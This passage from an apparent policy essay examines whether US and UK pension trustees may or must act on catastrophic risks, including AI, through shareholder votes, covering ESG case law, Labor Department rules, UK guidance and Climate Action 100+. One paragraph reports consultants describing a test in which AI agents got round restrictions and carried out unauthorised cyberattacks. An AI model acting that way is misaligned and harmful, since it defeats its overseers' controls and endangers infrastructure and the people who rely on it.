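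American Airlines (2025) asked the judge to reconsider, but sought only limited changes to the injunction. Martin and colleagues report that he refused in February 2026 but clarified several terms, and that he ordered the airline to pay Spence's lawyers about $4.6 million of the $7.9 million they wanted. The fee award may be the part of the case that most interests other lawyers. Before the award, Bloomberg Law's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits* (2025) had already observed that critics of ESG could use the courts to change company policies without winning damages.

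American could have appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas. The Climate Litigation Database's page on *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc.* lists no appeal, and the usual deadline of 30 days after the February ruling has passed. The judgment therefore appears to stand. It binds American but no other employer, and other courts need not follow it.

### The Labor Department changes its mind

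The Department of Labor writes the regulations under ERISA, and since the 1990s its position on wider risks has tended to change with the party in the White House. Democratic administrations have usually given fiduciaries more freedom to consider social and environmental factors, while Republican ones have warned them to be careful.

Almazora (2026), in *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*, describes the most recent changes. In November 2020 the first Trump administration told fiduciaries to focus on financial factors. The Biden administration declined to enforce that rule and replaced it in November 2022 with one that let fiduciaries weigh the economic effects of climate change and other ESG matters. If two funds were financially indistinguishable, a fiduciary could pick one for its other benefits. Employers could also consider workers' wishes when choosing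 which funds to offer, as long as the funds met financial criteria.

The 2022 rule was more cautious than its critics suggested, because it still barred fiduciaries from sacrificing returns or taking extra risk for goals unrelated to members' interests in the plan. O'Connor quoted those limits when he ruled against American.

Twenty-five states sued to block the rule in January 2023. Two months later Congress voted to cancel it, by 50 to 46 in the Senate and 216 to 204 in the House, but President Biden vetoed the measure. A federal judge in Texas upheld the rule later that year. In July 2024 an appeals court told him to reconsider, because the Supreme Court had just ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. He upheld the rule again in February 2025. In May the department, now under the Trump administration, told the appeals court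 it intended to replace the rule.

The Department of Labor published its proposed changes to the 2022 rule in November 2026. The new text would drop the explicit reference to ESG factors, the tiebreaker, and the provision on workers' wishes. It would also expressly apply the duty of loyalty to voting and to contact with companies. The public has 60 days to comment, so the 2022 rule will still be in force at the end of 2026.

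Accounts differ on how much the proposal would change. Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, describes it as a ban on taking ESG factors into account. Almazora describes a narrower rule, under which employers could keep an ESG fund if their records showed that they chose it on risk and return alone. Either version would affect few plans, since about 5% of 401(k) plans offered such a fund in 2025. The part on voting could matter much more because it covers ordinary index funds, which hold shares across nearly the whole stock market.

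The shareholder advocacy group As You Sow objected to the proposal in *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers' Retirement Security* (2026). The asset managers' trade association welcomed it as a way to preserve neutrality, even though its members would face tighter limits on their votes. They may be glad to have a reason to do less.

ERISA never gave much weight to a mandate from members. The proposal would remove the provision on workers' wishes, so fiduciaries would have to rely entirely on the financial argument for managing catastrophic risk.

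A separate proposal from March 2026 would protect fiduciaries who document six factors before choosing funds for a plan's menu. According to Manifest's *From Prudence and Loyalty to Maximum Discretion*, these are performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarking and complexity, and a fiduciary who considered all six would receive "significant deference". A committee could do this without considering what might cause an economic collapse.

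Congress could settle some of this. Martin and colleagues note that by February 2026 the House of Representatives had approved H.R. 2988, a bill meant to curb ESG investing by ERISA plans. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and will lapse in early January 2027 if it hasn't passed by then.

### Public funds follow state law

ERISA doesn't cover the pension funds of teachers, police officers and other state employees, whose trustees are bound by state law instead. The Illinois Sustainable Investing Act, in force since 2020, directs public pension boards to consider material sustainability factors, within the limits of financial prudence. Its categories of factors are broad enough that an AI developer's safety practices could plausibly count as corporate governance.

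Texas went the other way. Senate Bill 13, passed in 2021, directed state funds away from financial firms that the state considered to be boycotting energy companies, and some Texas public funds ended their contracts with BlackRock as a result. (Texas also led a group of states that brought an antitrust suit against BlackRock and two other large managers, which a later section covers.)

Spence pointed to those decisions as evidence that a prudent fiduciary would have dropped BlackRock. O'Connor disagreed, because the Texas funds had acted to comply with state policy, while an ERISA fiduciary may consider only members' financial interests. By that reasoning, a private plan that dropped BlackRock to protest its energy policy would also have risked breaching its duty of loyalty.

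### A vote for AI safety

Suppose a plan like American's has $26 billion, with 1% of it invested in an AI developer, and shareholders are voting on whether the developer should delay a new model for more testing. On the assumptions of the earlier break-even calculation, the delay would cost the plan $26 million, and a catastrophe would cost it about $12.9 billion. If the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the plan gains a little over $100 million on average, after subtracting the cost of the delay. The legal question is whether a vote for the delay is a financial decision or a breach of the duty of loyalty.

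Either side could quote O'Connor. He accepted that reducing a material risk purely for financial benefit isn't ESG investing. In one of his examples, an energy company pays for social programmes in a poor country where it has oil fields, and an investor approves because the spending makes the government less likely to seize the fields. The AI vote follows the same reasoning, except that most of the benefit goes to other companies in the plan. But the duty of loyalty is owed to the plan's members, who own a share of those companies too.

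Another of O'Connor's examples supports the opposite conclusion. An oil company expects demand to soar and plans to pump much more, and a large manager votes against the plan because of its own climate agenda. O'Connor counted this as ESG investing, even if the manager also saw some financial benefit, because the vote went against maximizing the company's profit and was partly for non-financial reasons. A lawyer suing over the AI vote would make the same argument about AI models.

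The substitution isn't quite fair, because the manager in the example has a climate agenda, and O'Connor didn't discuss a manager that cared only about the value of its other holdings. The example is also hard to reconcile with the test he stated later, under which fiduciaries are disloyal if other interests *primarily* motivated them. A committee member who fears for the plan and also for her children might pass that test and still count as disloyal under the example. Nearly everyone who takes AI catastrophe seriously has such mixed motives.

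The law professors Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff defend the strict view in *Reconciling Fiduciary Duty and Social Conscience* (2020). They argue that a trustee may use ESG factors only if the trustee reasonably believes that doing so will improve the beneficiaries' risk-adjusted return, and only if this is the trustee's sole motive. In their view, acting from mixed motives is a breach even if the investment does well.

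The AI vote could meet both conditions. The test is strict about motive, but nothing in it obviously prevents a trustee from counting gains elsewhere in the portfolio. An awkward consequence is that two committees could cast the same vote on the same evidence, and only the one whose members had also mentioned human extinction in their emails would be in legal trouble. Defenders of the rule would reply that courts can't observe motives directly, and that trustees who may serve two purposes can excuse almost any loss by citing the second. What came out about American's executives makes that worry plausible.

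Other lawyers think the greater danger lies in ignoring losses across the portfolio. *A Legal Framework for Impact* (2021), by the law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer, argues that investors whose financial goals depend on a sustainability problem will often have a duty to consider whether they can help solve it. ERISA offers some support for this. It requires fiduciaries to diversify to minimise the risk of large losses, and the department's regulations have long required them to judge an investment by its role in the whole portfolio. On this view, a committee acts imprudently if it looks only at the AI developer's lost sales, because it leaves out most of the relevant facts.

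But *Spence* makes such a claim very hard to win. O'Connor measured prudence by what other plans do, and hardly any of them study how their managers vote, let alone how those votes affect the risk of a catastrophe. A member would also have to show that the committee's failure caused a loss, which means showing that its votes could have changed what the developer did. The standard could change if several large plans began to study these questions, but until then a committee that does nothing is probably safe from liability.

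### What remains undecided

According to Martin and colleagues, no court other than O'Connor's has ruled on the substance of how ERISA's duties apply to ESG investing. No court has decided whether a fiduciary may accept a loss at one company because the plan's other holdings gain, or whether a fiduciary who never considers such trade-offs breaches its duty.

No one has tested how much evidence a small chance of an enormous loss requires, either. O'Connor wanted an objective and rigorous basis for calling something financial, and criticised BlackRock for asserting that its climate votes had one without showing it. Because prudence depends on the process, a committee wouldn't have to prove that the delay prevented anything, but it would need an analysis written before the vote by people with no stake in the answer. Even then, the 1-point reduction is a judgement. The other side's expert could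 put it at 0.01 points, which would turn the expected gain into an expected loss of nearly $25 million.

It is also unclear what loyalty means when members' interests differ. Each member of a 401(k) has a separate account. A 30-year-old pilot with everything in an index fund might gain from the delay, while a colleague who retires next year bears the cost and has fewer years to benefit. A third member, who keeps all her savings in the plan's credit union option, owns no shares. O'Connor recognised that a committee has to weigh short-term and long-term results because its members retire at different times, but the case did not require him to say how.

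Under current law, a committee without conflicts of interest can probably vote for the delay if it documents its decision carefully, but it is almost certainly not required to. The incentives favor opposing the delay more strongly than the law does. If the committee supports the delay, any plan member can sue over a $26 million loss, and the lawyers may be paid even if the court awards no damages. If it opposes the delay and nothing goes wrong, nobody will ever know what risk it took with members' money.

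## The duties of pension trustees in the United Kingdom

A British trustee facing the AI vote from the American example would have more freedom to support the delay. How much more depends on whether she thinks the law allows her to take catastrophic risks into account, obliges her to consider them, or obliges her to try to reduce them. Campaigners and critics often treat these three claims as one. British law clearly allows trustees to take such risks into account. It supports a duty to consider them in some cases, and gives very little support to a duty to reduce them.

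### The miners' pension fund

The modern law starts with *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), a case about the Mineworkers' Pension Scheme. In the early 1980s the scheme had ten trustees, five from the National Coal Board and five from the miners' union. The union's five, led by its president, Arthur Scargill, refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped buying foreign assets and pulled out of energy industries that competed with coal. The other five sued. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled that trustees must act in the beneficiaries' best interests, which for a pension normally means their best financial interests, whatever the trustees' own politics.

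Scargill argued that whatever helped the coal industry helped miners. Megarry found the connection too remote, because many of the beneficiaries were retired miners or miners' widows who would gain little from a thriving industry.

The same objection applies to using a pension fund to help prevent a catastrophe. The universal owner's argument seems to answer it better than Scargill's did, because the fund's own holdings would gain. Megarry distinguished Scargill's proposal from an American case in which the trustees of New York City's teachers' pension fund bought city bonds when the city was close to bankruptcy. They did so to protect the fund, since the city paid most of the contributions. A trustee who accepts a loss on an AI developer to protect the fund's other holdings is arguably closer to the New York trustees than to Scargill.

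Megarry allowed a narrow exception for moral objections. If all the beneficiaries were adults with strict views on matters such as alcohol or weapons, avoiding those industries might benefit them even at some financial cost. A scheme with 100,000 members could not meet the condition that all of them share such views.

### The two-part test

In 2014 the Law Commission, a public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, proposed a condition that trustees could meet. It first separated financial factors, meaning anything relevant to balancing returns against risks, from non-financial ones. Trustees may always take financial factors into account and should do so for financially material risks, according to *Law Commission document on Fiduciary Duties of Investment Intermediaries*, a summary by the PLSA, a trade body for pension schemes.

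Non-financial factors come from other concerns, such as improving members' quality of life or showing disapproval of an industry. Trustees may generally act on one if

1. they have good reason to think that members would share the concern, and
2. the decision does not involve a risk of significant financial detriment to the fund.

The Commission's reports don't have the force of law, but in a 2020 Supreme Court judgment on local government pensions, Lord Carnwath wrote that these criteria were now generally accepted as lawful, and that he agreed. The Financial Markets Law Committee's *Pension Fund Trustees and Fiduciary Duties* (2024) quotes the passage and adds that some lawyers still disagree with the criteria. A committee of the Association of Pension Lawyers published the best-known dissent in June 2020.

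Whether a factor is financial depends on the trustee's motive for considering it. A trustee who votes for safety testing at an AI developer because a loss of control could halve the scheme's assets is using a financial factor. If she votes for it because people would die, the factor is non-financial and she has to pass the two-part test. This approach is much more lenient about mixed motives than the American reasoning, because a trustee may lawfully act on the humanitarian motive if she passes that test.

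### Risks that are hard to put numbers on

The FMLC wrote its paper because trustees were still unsure how these duties applied to climate change. Its working group, chaired by the High Court judge Sir Robin Knowles, included pension lawyers and investors, with observers from the Treasury and the Pensions Regulator. The paper is a general explanation, not legal advice, and the committee expressly avoided encouraging any particular policy.

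Several of its points help trustees who worry about catastrophes. Courts broadly don't judge trustees with hindsight or expect perfect foresight. Too much caution can be as much of a failing as too little. In most decisions about risk and return, the relevant factors include the economic and financial systems in which the fund exists.

If an adviser leaves out something relevant, the trustees must take it into account themselves. For example, if a consultant's model covers recessions and interest rates but contains nothing like a severe pandemic, trustees who think a pandemic could seriously damage the fund shouldn't simply approve the result.

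Regulations on pension investment, amended in 2019, define financially material considerations to include environmental, social and governance matters, including climate change, "which the trustees of the scheme consider financially material". This wording gives trustees a lot of discretion. If they honestly conclude that a risk is not financially material to their scheme, they do not have to consider it further under this definition.

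Some advisers describe the duty more strongly. The consultancy WTW wrote in *Tips for 2026* (2025) that updated guidance from the Pensions Regulator had clarified that climate and ESG risks are financially material and that trustees must consider them. This is nearly accurate for climate, because larger schemes must manage and report on climate risks. No equivalent reporting duty covers pandemics, nuclear war or AI.

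### Parliament leaves system-level risk out of the Act

Campaigners tried to get system-level risk into legislation. In July 2025 the Impact Investing Institute published a legal paper, *Proposed draft changes to the Occupational Pension Schemes (Investment) Regulations 2005*, which set out amendments to clarify which factors trustees may use. Later that year the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed a new clause for the Pension Schemes Bill that would have allowed trustees to consider system-level factors, members' views and the foreseeable effects of investments on members' standards of living. The campaign group ShareAction had argued for the change, and 34 MPs from several parties backed it, according to mallowstreet's *Statutory guidance set to clarify fiduciary duty*.

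The trade magazine IPE reported in December 2025 that the pensions minister, Torsten Bell, had instead promised to develop statutory guidance, which is guidance that an Act of Parliament provides for. One amendment that came before the House of Lords in March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Pension Schemes Bill* (2026), would have required the government to issue the guidance within six months. The amendment covered climate change, environmental and social factors, and members' standards of living.

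The Lords rejected the government's provision, and the Pension Schemes Act 2026 became law without it, as the law firm Linklaters explains in *Pension Schemes Act 2026*. Another firm, CMS, called the defeat surprising and noted that the minister had promised to put the guidance on a statutory footing later.

Some lawyers doubted that trustees needed guidance. Slaughter and May's *Pensions Essentials March 2026* (2026) pointed to a lack of evidence that trustees misunderstand their powers. Without such evidence, the firm saw little purpose in guidance except to push trustees towards a wider range of assets. The objection has some merit, because if the law already permits something, guidance mainly helps trustees whose advisers are more cautious than the law requires. It is hard to know how many such trustees there are.

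### The draft guidance of November 2026

The government published a draft anyway on November 5, 2026. Knowles chaired the working group behind it. The group's 13 original members included representatives of Nest and the Universities Superannuation Scheme, two of the country's biggest pension schemes, and some of the members had also worked on the FMLC paper, according to IPE.

Conway reports in *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation* that, under the draft guidance, a financially material consideration can arise from a single investment, the portfolio, the economy or the wider system. Trustees should feel confident considering long-term and systemic factors that could affect investment outcomes, even if the risks are uncertain or hard to quantify. They may consider members' future living costs where there is a credible financial connection. If a scheme can't manage a systemic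 risk alone, working with other investors may be appropriate.

The draft is much more favourable to considering catastrophic risk than anything in American retirement law. Its examples of potentially material factors include climate change, biodiversity loss and "technological developments". The last could easily cover AI, though it applies equally to investment opportunities and disasters. Trustees would still decide which factors matter to their own scheme, and the draft would create no new duties.

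The Conservative MP Peter Bedford tried to find out what that meant in practice by putting written questions to Bell. On November 23, Bell confirmed that ESG factors are relevant where trustees consider them financially material (Bedford and Bell 2026, *Pension Funds*). Bedford also asked whether the guidance would protect trustees who leave out factors that nobody has quantified. In the same reply, Bell said that the guidance creates no new "legal duties, protections or liabilities".

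Bedford then asked whether trustees may accept lower expected returns where they judge a system risk to be material. This is the central legal question in the AI vote, and Bell didn't answer it. According to Bedford and Bell, he replied on November 27 that trustees must use their own judgement, take advice and act in members' best interests, and he gave the identical reply when Bedford asked what legal advice the government had on whether trustees who decline to act on unquantified factors would breach their duties.

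A pension scheme that swaps shares for government bonds accepts a lower expected return in exchange for safety. This seems clearly lawful, since trustees have to balance returns against risks. A shareholder vote for an AI developer to take a precaution is harder to justify, because bonds reliably make the fund safer, while the vote does so only if the developer takes the precaution and its rivals don't undo the benefit.

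### Whether members would share the concern

A trustee who can't make the financial case for acting may still be able to use the two-part test. For most catastrophes, the part about members' views may be harder to meet than it looks. Hardly anyone is indifferent to a pandemic that kills tens of millions, but members can share that concern and still object to their pension fund acting on it at their expense.

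The best evidence on that comes from the Netherlands. Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the pension fund for Dutch shop workers, already pressed companies on three of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, including climate action. In 2018 it asked members whether to add a fourth, and its board promised beforehand to follow their choice. That promise gave members' answers real consequences, which answers to an ordinary opinion poll don't have.

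*Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* (Bauer, Ruof and colleagues, 2021) reports two surveys run with the fund, of 1,669 and 3,186 members. About two-thirds were willing to expand the programme, even when they expected it to reduce returns. In the binding vote, 67.9% were in favour and 10.8% against, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova.

However, only about 3.4% of the 49,552 members invited to the survey answered the question, according to *Dutch fund commits to member preferences* (2019), so the supporters made up roughly 2.3% of everyone the fund had asked. People who answer a survey on sustainable investment probably support it more than those who don't.

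Maastricht University's *Pension fund more green thanks to participants* reports that a later study with the same fund, in 2020, confirmed the result. More recently, researchers brought together a randomly selected, representative group of the fund's members to discuss impact investing, which aims at a social or environmental benefit as well as a return. The group supported more of it, and a majority in a larger vote then chose to raise it to 2–5% of the portfolio, according to Amsterdam Business School's *A case for increasing impact investment* (2026). Random selection reduces the problem of enthusiasts volunteering, although some of those selected will always decline.

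These results make it plausible that many members would accept a small cost to prevent a catastrophe, but they don't show that members would support slowing down AI. Some members work for technology companies, and others may think that a delay would lead to deaths by holding back new medicines. The Law Commission expected trustees to stick to financial factors on issues that clearly divide their members. A scheme that wanted to rely on the two-part test for AI would therefore be wise to ask its members about the specific action it planned. Trustees would learn much more from asking "Should we vote for independent safety testing, even if this slightly lowers returns?" than from asking whether AI is dangerous.

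### Significant financial detriment

The Law Commission didn't put a number on "significant". In the earlier break-even calculation, one developer's precaution cost the fund 0.1% of its assets, which is less than their value might change on a quiet day. A court would be unlikely to call that significant. When every AI company took the precaution, the cost rose to 1.5%, and trustees would want a strong financial case before accepting a loss of that size.

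Excluding AI companies entirely could cost far more. If they made up 15% of the portfolio and returned 15% a year for five years, while everything else returned 5%, a scheme that excluded them at the start would end up about 8% smaller than one that kept them. Voting is therefore easier to justify under the test than exclusion, because a vote puts only a small part of the holding's value at risk.

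The test also gives trustees some room to act where the financial argument undervalues human extinction. The $100 billion fund in the earlier example rejected a precaution that would have cut the chance of extinction by 0.09 percentage points, because it fell about $11 million short of paying for itself. A British trustee could count the lives saved as a non-financial factor and accept that shortfall, which is about 0.01% of the fund. She would need good reason to think that members shared her concern about extinction, which shouldn't be difficult. It would be much harder to convince anyone that the precaution would reduce the risk by 0.09 percentage points.

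### AI exposure in pension portfolios

In October 2026 the Pensions Regulator published guidance on AI, but it was mainly about the danger that AI shares fall. The regulator's announcement, reprinted in Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on "hidden" AI risks in pension portfolios*, warns that even a diversified portfolio may have hidden exposure because so many parts of the economy now depend on AI. Trustees should

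- add up their direct and indirect exposure across all types of asset,
- test the portfolio against severe but plausible market conditions,
- check whether diversification would still work if assets that normally move separately fell together,
- challenge their advisers and managers, and
- take action in proportion to the scheme's circumstances.

Suppose a £1 billion scheme holds £120 million of AI shares through an index fund. It also has £40 million of bonds that paid for data centres and £30 million in a fund that owns the power stations supplying them. If the shares halve, the bonds lose 15% and the power fund loses 30%, the scheme loses £75 million. Frightened investors may also sell shares in other companies. If the scheme's remaining £380 million of shares fall by 20%, it loses another £76 million, bringing the total to £151 million. A trustee who had looked only at the AI shares would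 have expected to lose £60 million.

The Equable Institute, a research group, estimated that the 25 largest public pension systems in the United States held between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies, as reported in Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms' AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions'*. Among the ten most exposed funds, these holdings ranged from 10.4% of assets at CalPERS, which covers California's public employees, to 18.7% at Colorado PERA. The funds probably hold much of this because they track an index.

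The estimate could be too high or too low, because it counts all of Apple and Tesla as AI-related but leaves out some private investments and debt, the hidden exposures that the British regulator has in mind. It is also a poor measure of influence over dangerous AI systems, since eight of the fifteen biggest holdings are companies that make chips or chipmaking machines.

Trimming a fund's holdings is a bet, and trustees can reasonably disagree about whether to make it. CalPERS had $65.2 billion in these companies. If it sold half and the shares then halved, it would avoid a loss of $16.3 billion, or 2.6% of its assets. If they doubled, it would miss a gain of $32.6 billion, less whatever it earned on the money elsewhere.

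The regulator doesn't mention harm from AI systems in its announcement. Trustees could include such harm in their severe scenarios, for instance an AI-enabled attack that stops payment systems for a month, to learn how much the scheme might lose. But the regulator doesn't ask them in the announcement to press developers for better safeguards, and a scheme that responded by selling its AI shares would have done what the regulator wanted while giving up its shareholder votes.

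Some consultants go further. In Actuarial Post's *Recent AI developments*, Andrew McCollum and Sanjay Joshi of the consultancy Hymans Robertson discuss a test in which large numbers of AI agents reportedly got round restrictions and carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. They see a systemic risk to infrastructure and financial markets, and suggest that stewardship on AI may deserve a higher priority. (Railpen, which runs the railway workers' pensions, already has a policy for voting on AI, covered in a later section.)

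Discussing AI risk in financial terms can easily shift attention from preventing a catastrophe to protecting profits. In the same article, McCollum and Joshi describe a former Anthropic researcher's warning that companies are building powerful systems faster than they can reliably control them. They write that growing attention to such warnings could lead to stricter regulation and slower deployment, which could reduce AI companies' profits but which an investor trying to prevent a catastrophe might welcome.

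### When trustees do nothing

Trustees' permission to consider these risks is fairly secure, but making them do so is harder. Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, two academics who were members of the Universities Superannuation Scheme, found this when they sued the directors of the scheme's corporate trustee. They objected, among other things, that the directors kept investing in fossil fuels without an adequate plan to stop.

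In *McGaughey v Universities Superannuation Scheme* (2023), the Court of Appeal refused to let the case go ahead, largely because McGaughey and Davies had brought a derivative claim, in which someone sues directors on a company's behalf for harm done to the company. The court found that they had not shown that the fossil fuel investments had caused the company a loss, or that the directors had improperly benefited at its expense. A claim against the trustee company itself for breach of trust would have been more natural. The court therefore didn't decide how much climate risk a trustee may ignore, but its ruling is unlikely to encourage other members to sue.

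An Australian pension fund member achieved more through a settlement. Mark McVeigh sued the Retail Employees Superannuation Trust (REST) in 2018, when he was in his early twenties and could not draw his pension until 2055. He first sought information on how the fund was handling climate risk, then added a claim that its trustee had failed to act with proper care. The fund settled in November 2020, just before trial. It publicly accepted that climate change was a material, direct and current financial risk, and agreed to test its portfolio against climate scenarios and to aim for net-zero emissions across its investments by 2050.

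*McVeigh v REST*, which campaigners often cite as a turning point, is weak legal authority even in Australia, because it was settled, and a settlement binds only the parties and sets no precedent. REST may have settled simply to avoid a long trial and bad publicity, and most of its promises concerned measuring, reporting and managing its own exposure to climate risk. The case may well still have frightened other funds into taking climate change more seriously.

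A British pension scheme member suing trustees over AI could quote one useful sentence from the Law Commission, which wrote in 2017 that trustees can't refuse to consider non-financial factors in every circumstance, "however serious the potential harm to scheme members". That probably makes a blanket refusal to discuss human extinction hard to defend. But a court would be very unlikely to interfere if trustees discussed it for an hour, recorded why they don't think their scheme can do anything useful, and took no further action.

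### Why a duty to act needs the power to act

In *In the Line of Duty?*, a study commissioned by the World Bank, Walkate and Stewart (2024) examined whether fiduciary duty stops investors from acting on systemic risks, especially climate change and the loss of nature. They reviewed the literature and drew on about 30 interviews with lawyers, investors, academics and campaigners. They concluded that fiduciary duty is "neither a blocker nor an enabler". It already allows investors to act on a risk, and might even require them to, if the risk is evidently material and they can do something about it. Walkate and Stewart think that investors usually fall short on both conditions, especially the ability to do something about the risk.

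On this view, rewriting the duty wouldn't help much, because it wouldn't give investors the budgets, skills or democratic mandate to change whole economies. Walkate and Stewart recommend that worried investors lobby governments, which have more power to solve such problems, and expect only modest results from pressure on companies. They also fear that relying on investors distracts from public policy.

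Their conclusion fits climate change better than AI, because an investor in AI can ask one developer for a specific measure, such as an outside safety test. But founders whose shares carry extra votes can ignore the request, and a single scheme owns very little of the company. A £1 billion scheme with 1% of its money in a developer worth £1 trillion owns 0.001% of it. If the law required trustees to act only when they could change the outcome by themselves, it would require almost none of them to act.

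Schemes that voted together might have influence, and the draft guidance would encourage them to work together. But a trustee who did not join them could still truthfully say that her scheme's 0.001% share made no difference, and a member who sued her would have to prove otherwise.

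## Joint investor pressure on oil companies and the antitrust case against it

A pension scheme that owns 0.001% of a company is unlikely to change it alone, so investors worried about climate change have worked together. Their largest campaign, Climate Action 100+, began in December 2017 and is probably the longest large-scale test of whether shareholders can jointly reduce a global risk. Oil companies responded by making many promises and disclosing much more, but they made little lasting cut to their oil and gas production. The campaign also became evidence in an antitrust suit, which matters to anyone who hopes that investors will jointly ask AI developers to slow down.

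### How Climate Action 100+ worked

The campaign started with 225 investors and grew to about 700, from church pension funds to some of the largest asset managers. BlackRock and State Street joined in 2020, but Vanguard did not. Members focused on fewer than 200 heavy emitters, including most of the big listed oil companies. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025), members committed to ask each company to cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement, make its board accountable for climate risk, and disclose more under a common framework.

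One or more lead investors handled talks with each company. They arranged meetings, agreed on an agenda with other members, and checked whether the company kept its promises. This let a fund with three stewardship staff prepare seriously for one or two companies and support other members' work on the rest. Each member still decided how to cast its own votes.

The Dutch asset manager Robeco and the Church of England Pensions Board led the investors' engagement with Shell. In a joint statement with them in December 2018, Shell agreed to set short-term targets for the carbon footprint of the energy it sold and to link executives' pay to those targets. But the targets were for emissions per unit of energy, and a company that cuts those by 20% while selling 30% more energy increases its total emissions by 4%. The Pensions Board lost patience and announced in June 2023 that it would sell its Shell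 shares. In March 2024, Shell weakened its target for 2030 and dropped the one for 2035.

BP went further and promised in 2020 to produce 40% less oil and gas by 2030. It lowered the target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025, after the hedge fund Elliott had bought a large stake and begun to press for higher returns. Shareholders who want an oil company to cut production can't stop others from pressing it to produce more.

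### ExxonMobil after Engine No. 1

In 2021, the hedge fund Engine No. 1's candidates won three seats on Exxon's board. The fund had spent about $35 million on Exxon shares, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024). BlackRock's stake was more than 300 times as large.

Engine No. 1's argument was largely financial. NYU Stern's *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil* (2021) shows that Exxon had performed worse than its peers over the previous decade. Fortune (2021) reported that the fund also argued that carbon capture was very unlikely to spare an oil major from transforming its business if the world decarbonised quickly.

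Individual savers owned about 40% of Exxon and usually sided with management, so the fund needed support from nearly all the big institutions. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and the large public pension funds of California and New York each backed at least two of the fund's four candidates (Skadden, *What the Exxon Mobil Shareholder Votes Mean*, 2021). BlackRock supported three because it thought Exxon's directors lacked experience in the energy industry and the company's strategy was too weak for a low-carbon economy. Vanguard supported two (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?*, 2021). BlackRock also voted to keep Exxon's chief executive, which annoyed environmental groups (Bloomberg, *Exxon CEO Is Dealt Stinging Setback at Hands of New Activist*).

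Exxon now produces more than it did before the vote. In May 2026, ExxonMobil (2026) told investors that it had historically produced 3.7 or 3.8 million barrels of oil equivalent a day, was already close to five million, and would reach 5.5 million by 2030. Some of the increase came from buying another producer, Pioneer, in 2024, which transferred existing wells without adding to the world's supply. But Exxon also plans to double its output from the Permian Basin oilfield, where Pioneer operated, to 2.5 million barrels a day by 2030, according to S&P Global.

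The company has also built a carbon capture business, with contracts to take about 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from other firms. By comparison, burning 5.5 million barrels a day would release very roughly 800 million tonnes a year. Exxon has also become less patient with shareholders. In January 2024 it sued two small investors to keep their climate resolution off the ballot, and it continued the case after they withdrew the resolution.

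The result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that winning board seats would lead to less oil, but it would be too simple to call the campaign a failure. Some of the institutions that voted for the new directors mainly wanted better returns, and oil became much more profitable after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The three directors were a minority on a board of twelve, and they owed their duty to Exxon, not to the rest of BlackRock's portfolio.

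### What the studies measured

Climate Action 100+'s published scores show that in March 2022, 69% of the companies it pressed had promised to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, but only about 5% had committed to align their capital spending with their targets. Valeria Piani, who chairs the campaign's steering committee, defends it in *Climate Action 100+* by pointing to European utilities that adopted 1.5°C targets, and to better disclosure and planning in Asia and Latin America. These are real changes in what companies say and plan, but a company can make them all without emitting less.

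The campaign's effect on emissions is hard to measure because its members targeted the biggest emitters, which also face the most pressure from governments and courts. If those companies cut emissions faster than others, regulation might be the reason.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Florian Heeb and Julian Kölbel worked with an index provider that sent letters to 300 companies, chosen at random from 1,227. The letters encouraged them to commit to a science-based climate target in order to stay in the provider's climate indices. A year later, 21.0% of these companies had made the commitment, compared with 15.7% of the rest, so the letters led to roughly one extra commitment for every 19 sent. The experiment didn't show whether the companies then cut their emissions.

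Three other studies looked at emissions directly, and they disagree:

- José Azar, Miguel Duro and colleagues (2021) studied large companies around the world that belong to MSCI's stock indices. Where BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned more of a company, its emissions tended to be lower afterwards, especially in later years, when the three had publicly committed to act on such issues. This is a correlation, and the managers' stakes may go together with other things that lower emissions.
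- Matthew Kahn, John Matsusaka and Chong Shu (2023) studied US public pension funds and treated those under Democratic control as green. To get closer to cause and effect, they used shifts in political control and changes in shareholdings that followed gains or losses on a fund's other assets. Companies cut their emissions when green funds owned more of them. Constructive engagement seemed to work better than hostile votes and resolutions.
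- Vaska Atta-Darkua and colleagues (2023) studied investors that had joined climate initiatives. The emissions attributable to their portfolios fell, mainly because they moved money into cleaner companies. There was little sign that they got companies to pollute less.

The second study is the best evidence that shareholders can reduce emissions, but it examines who owns the shares and doesn't isolate the added effect of a joint campaign. None of the three studies shows that investors persuaded oil companies to leave oil in the ground. Even if one company left its oil there, rivals might pump more instead, as Gordon argued about Condon's ExxonMobil example.

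### Managers leave and pension funds object

In 2023 Climate Action 100+ began asking companies to act on their plans as well as disclose information. By then Republican politicians were investigating whether the campaign broke antitrust law. In February 2024 State Street, JPMorgan's asset management arm and the bond manager PIMCO left the campaign, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business, so its US business no longer took part.

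The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a related group, fared worse. Its members had committed to vote and engage in a way consistent with reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 across all the money they managed. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street joined in 2021. Vanguard left in December 2022. BlackRock left in January 2025, and the initiative suspended its activities days later. It relaunched in early 2026 with a commitment that no longer required members to aim for net zero by 2050.

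Many of the managers' clients were unhappy. Asset owners with $3.7 trillion, including Railpen and the United Nations' staff pension fund, called on managers to stay in the initiative or join it. Brunel Pension Partnership's *Asset Owner Statement on Net Zero Asset Managers (NZAM)* says that managing climate-related financial risk is "not optional". The People's Pension, a British scheme, had already moved £28 billion away from State Street in early 2025. But the managers also have clients in Texas, and $3.7 trillion is about a quarter of what BlackRock alone manages.

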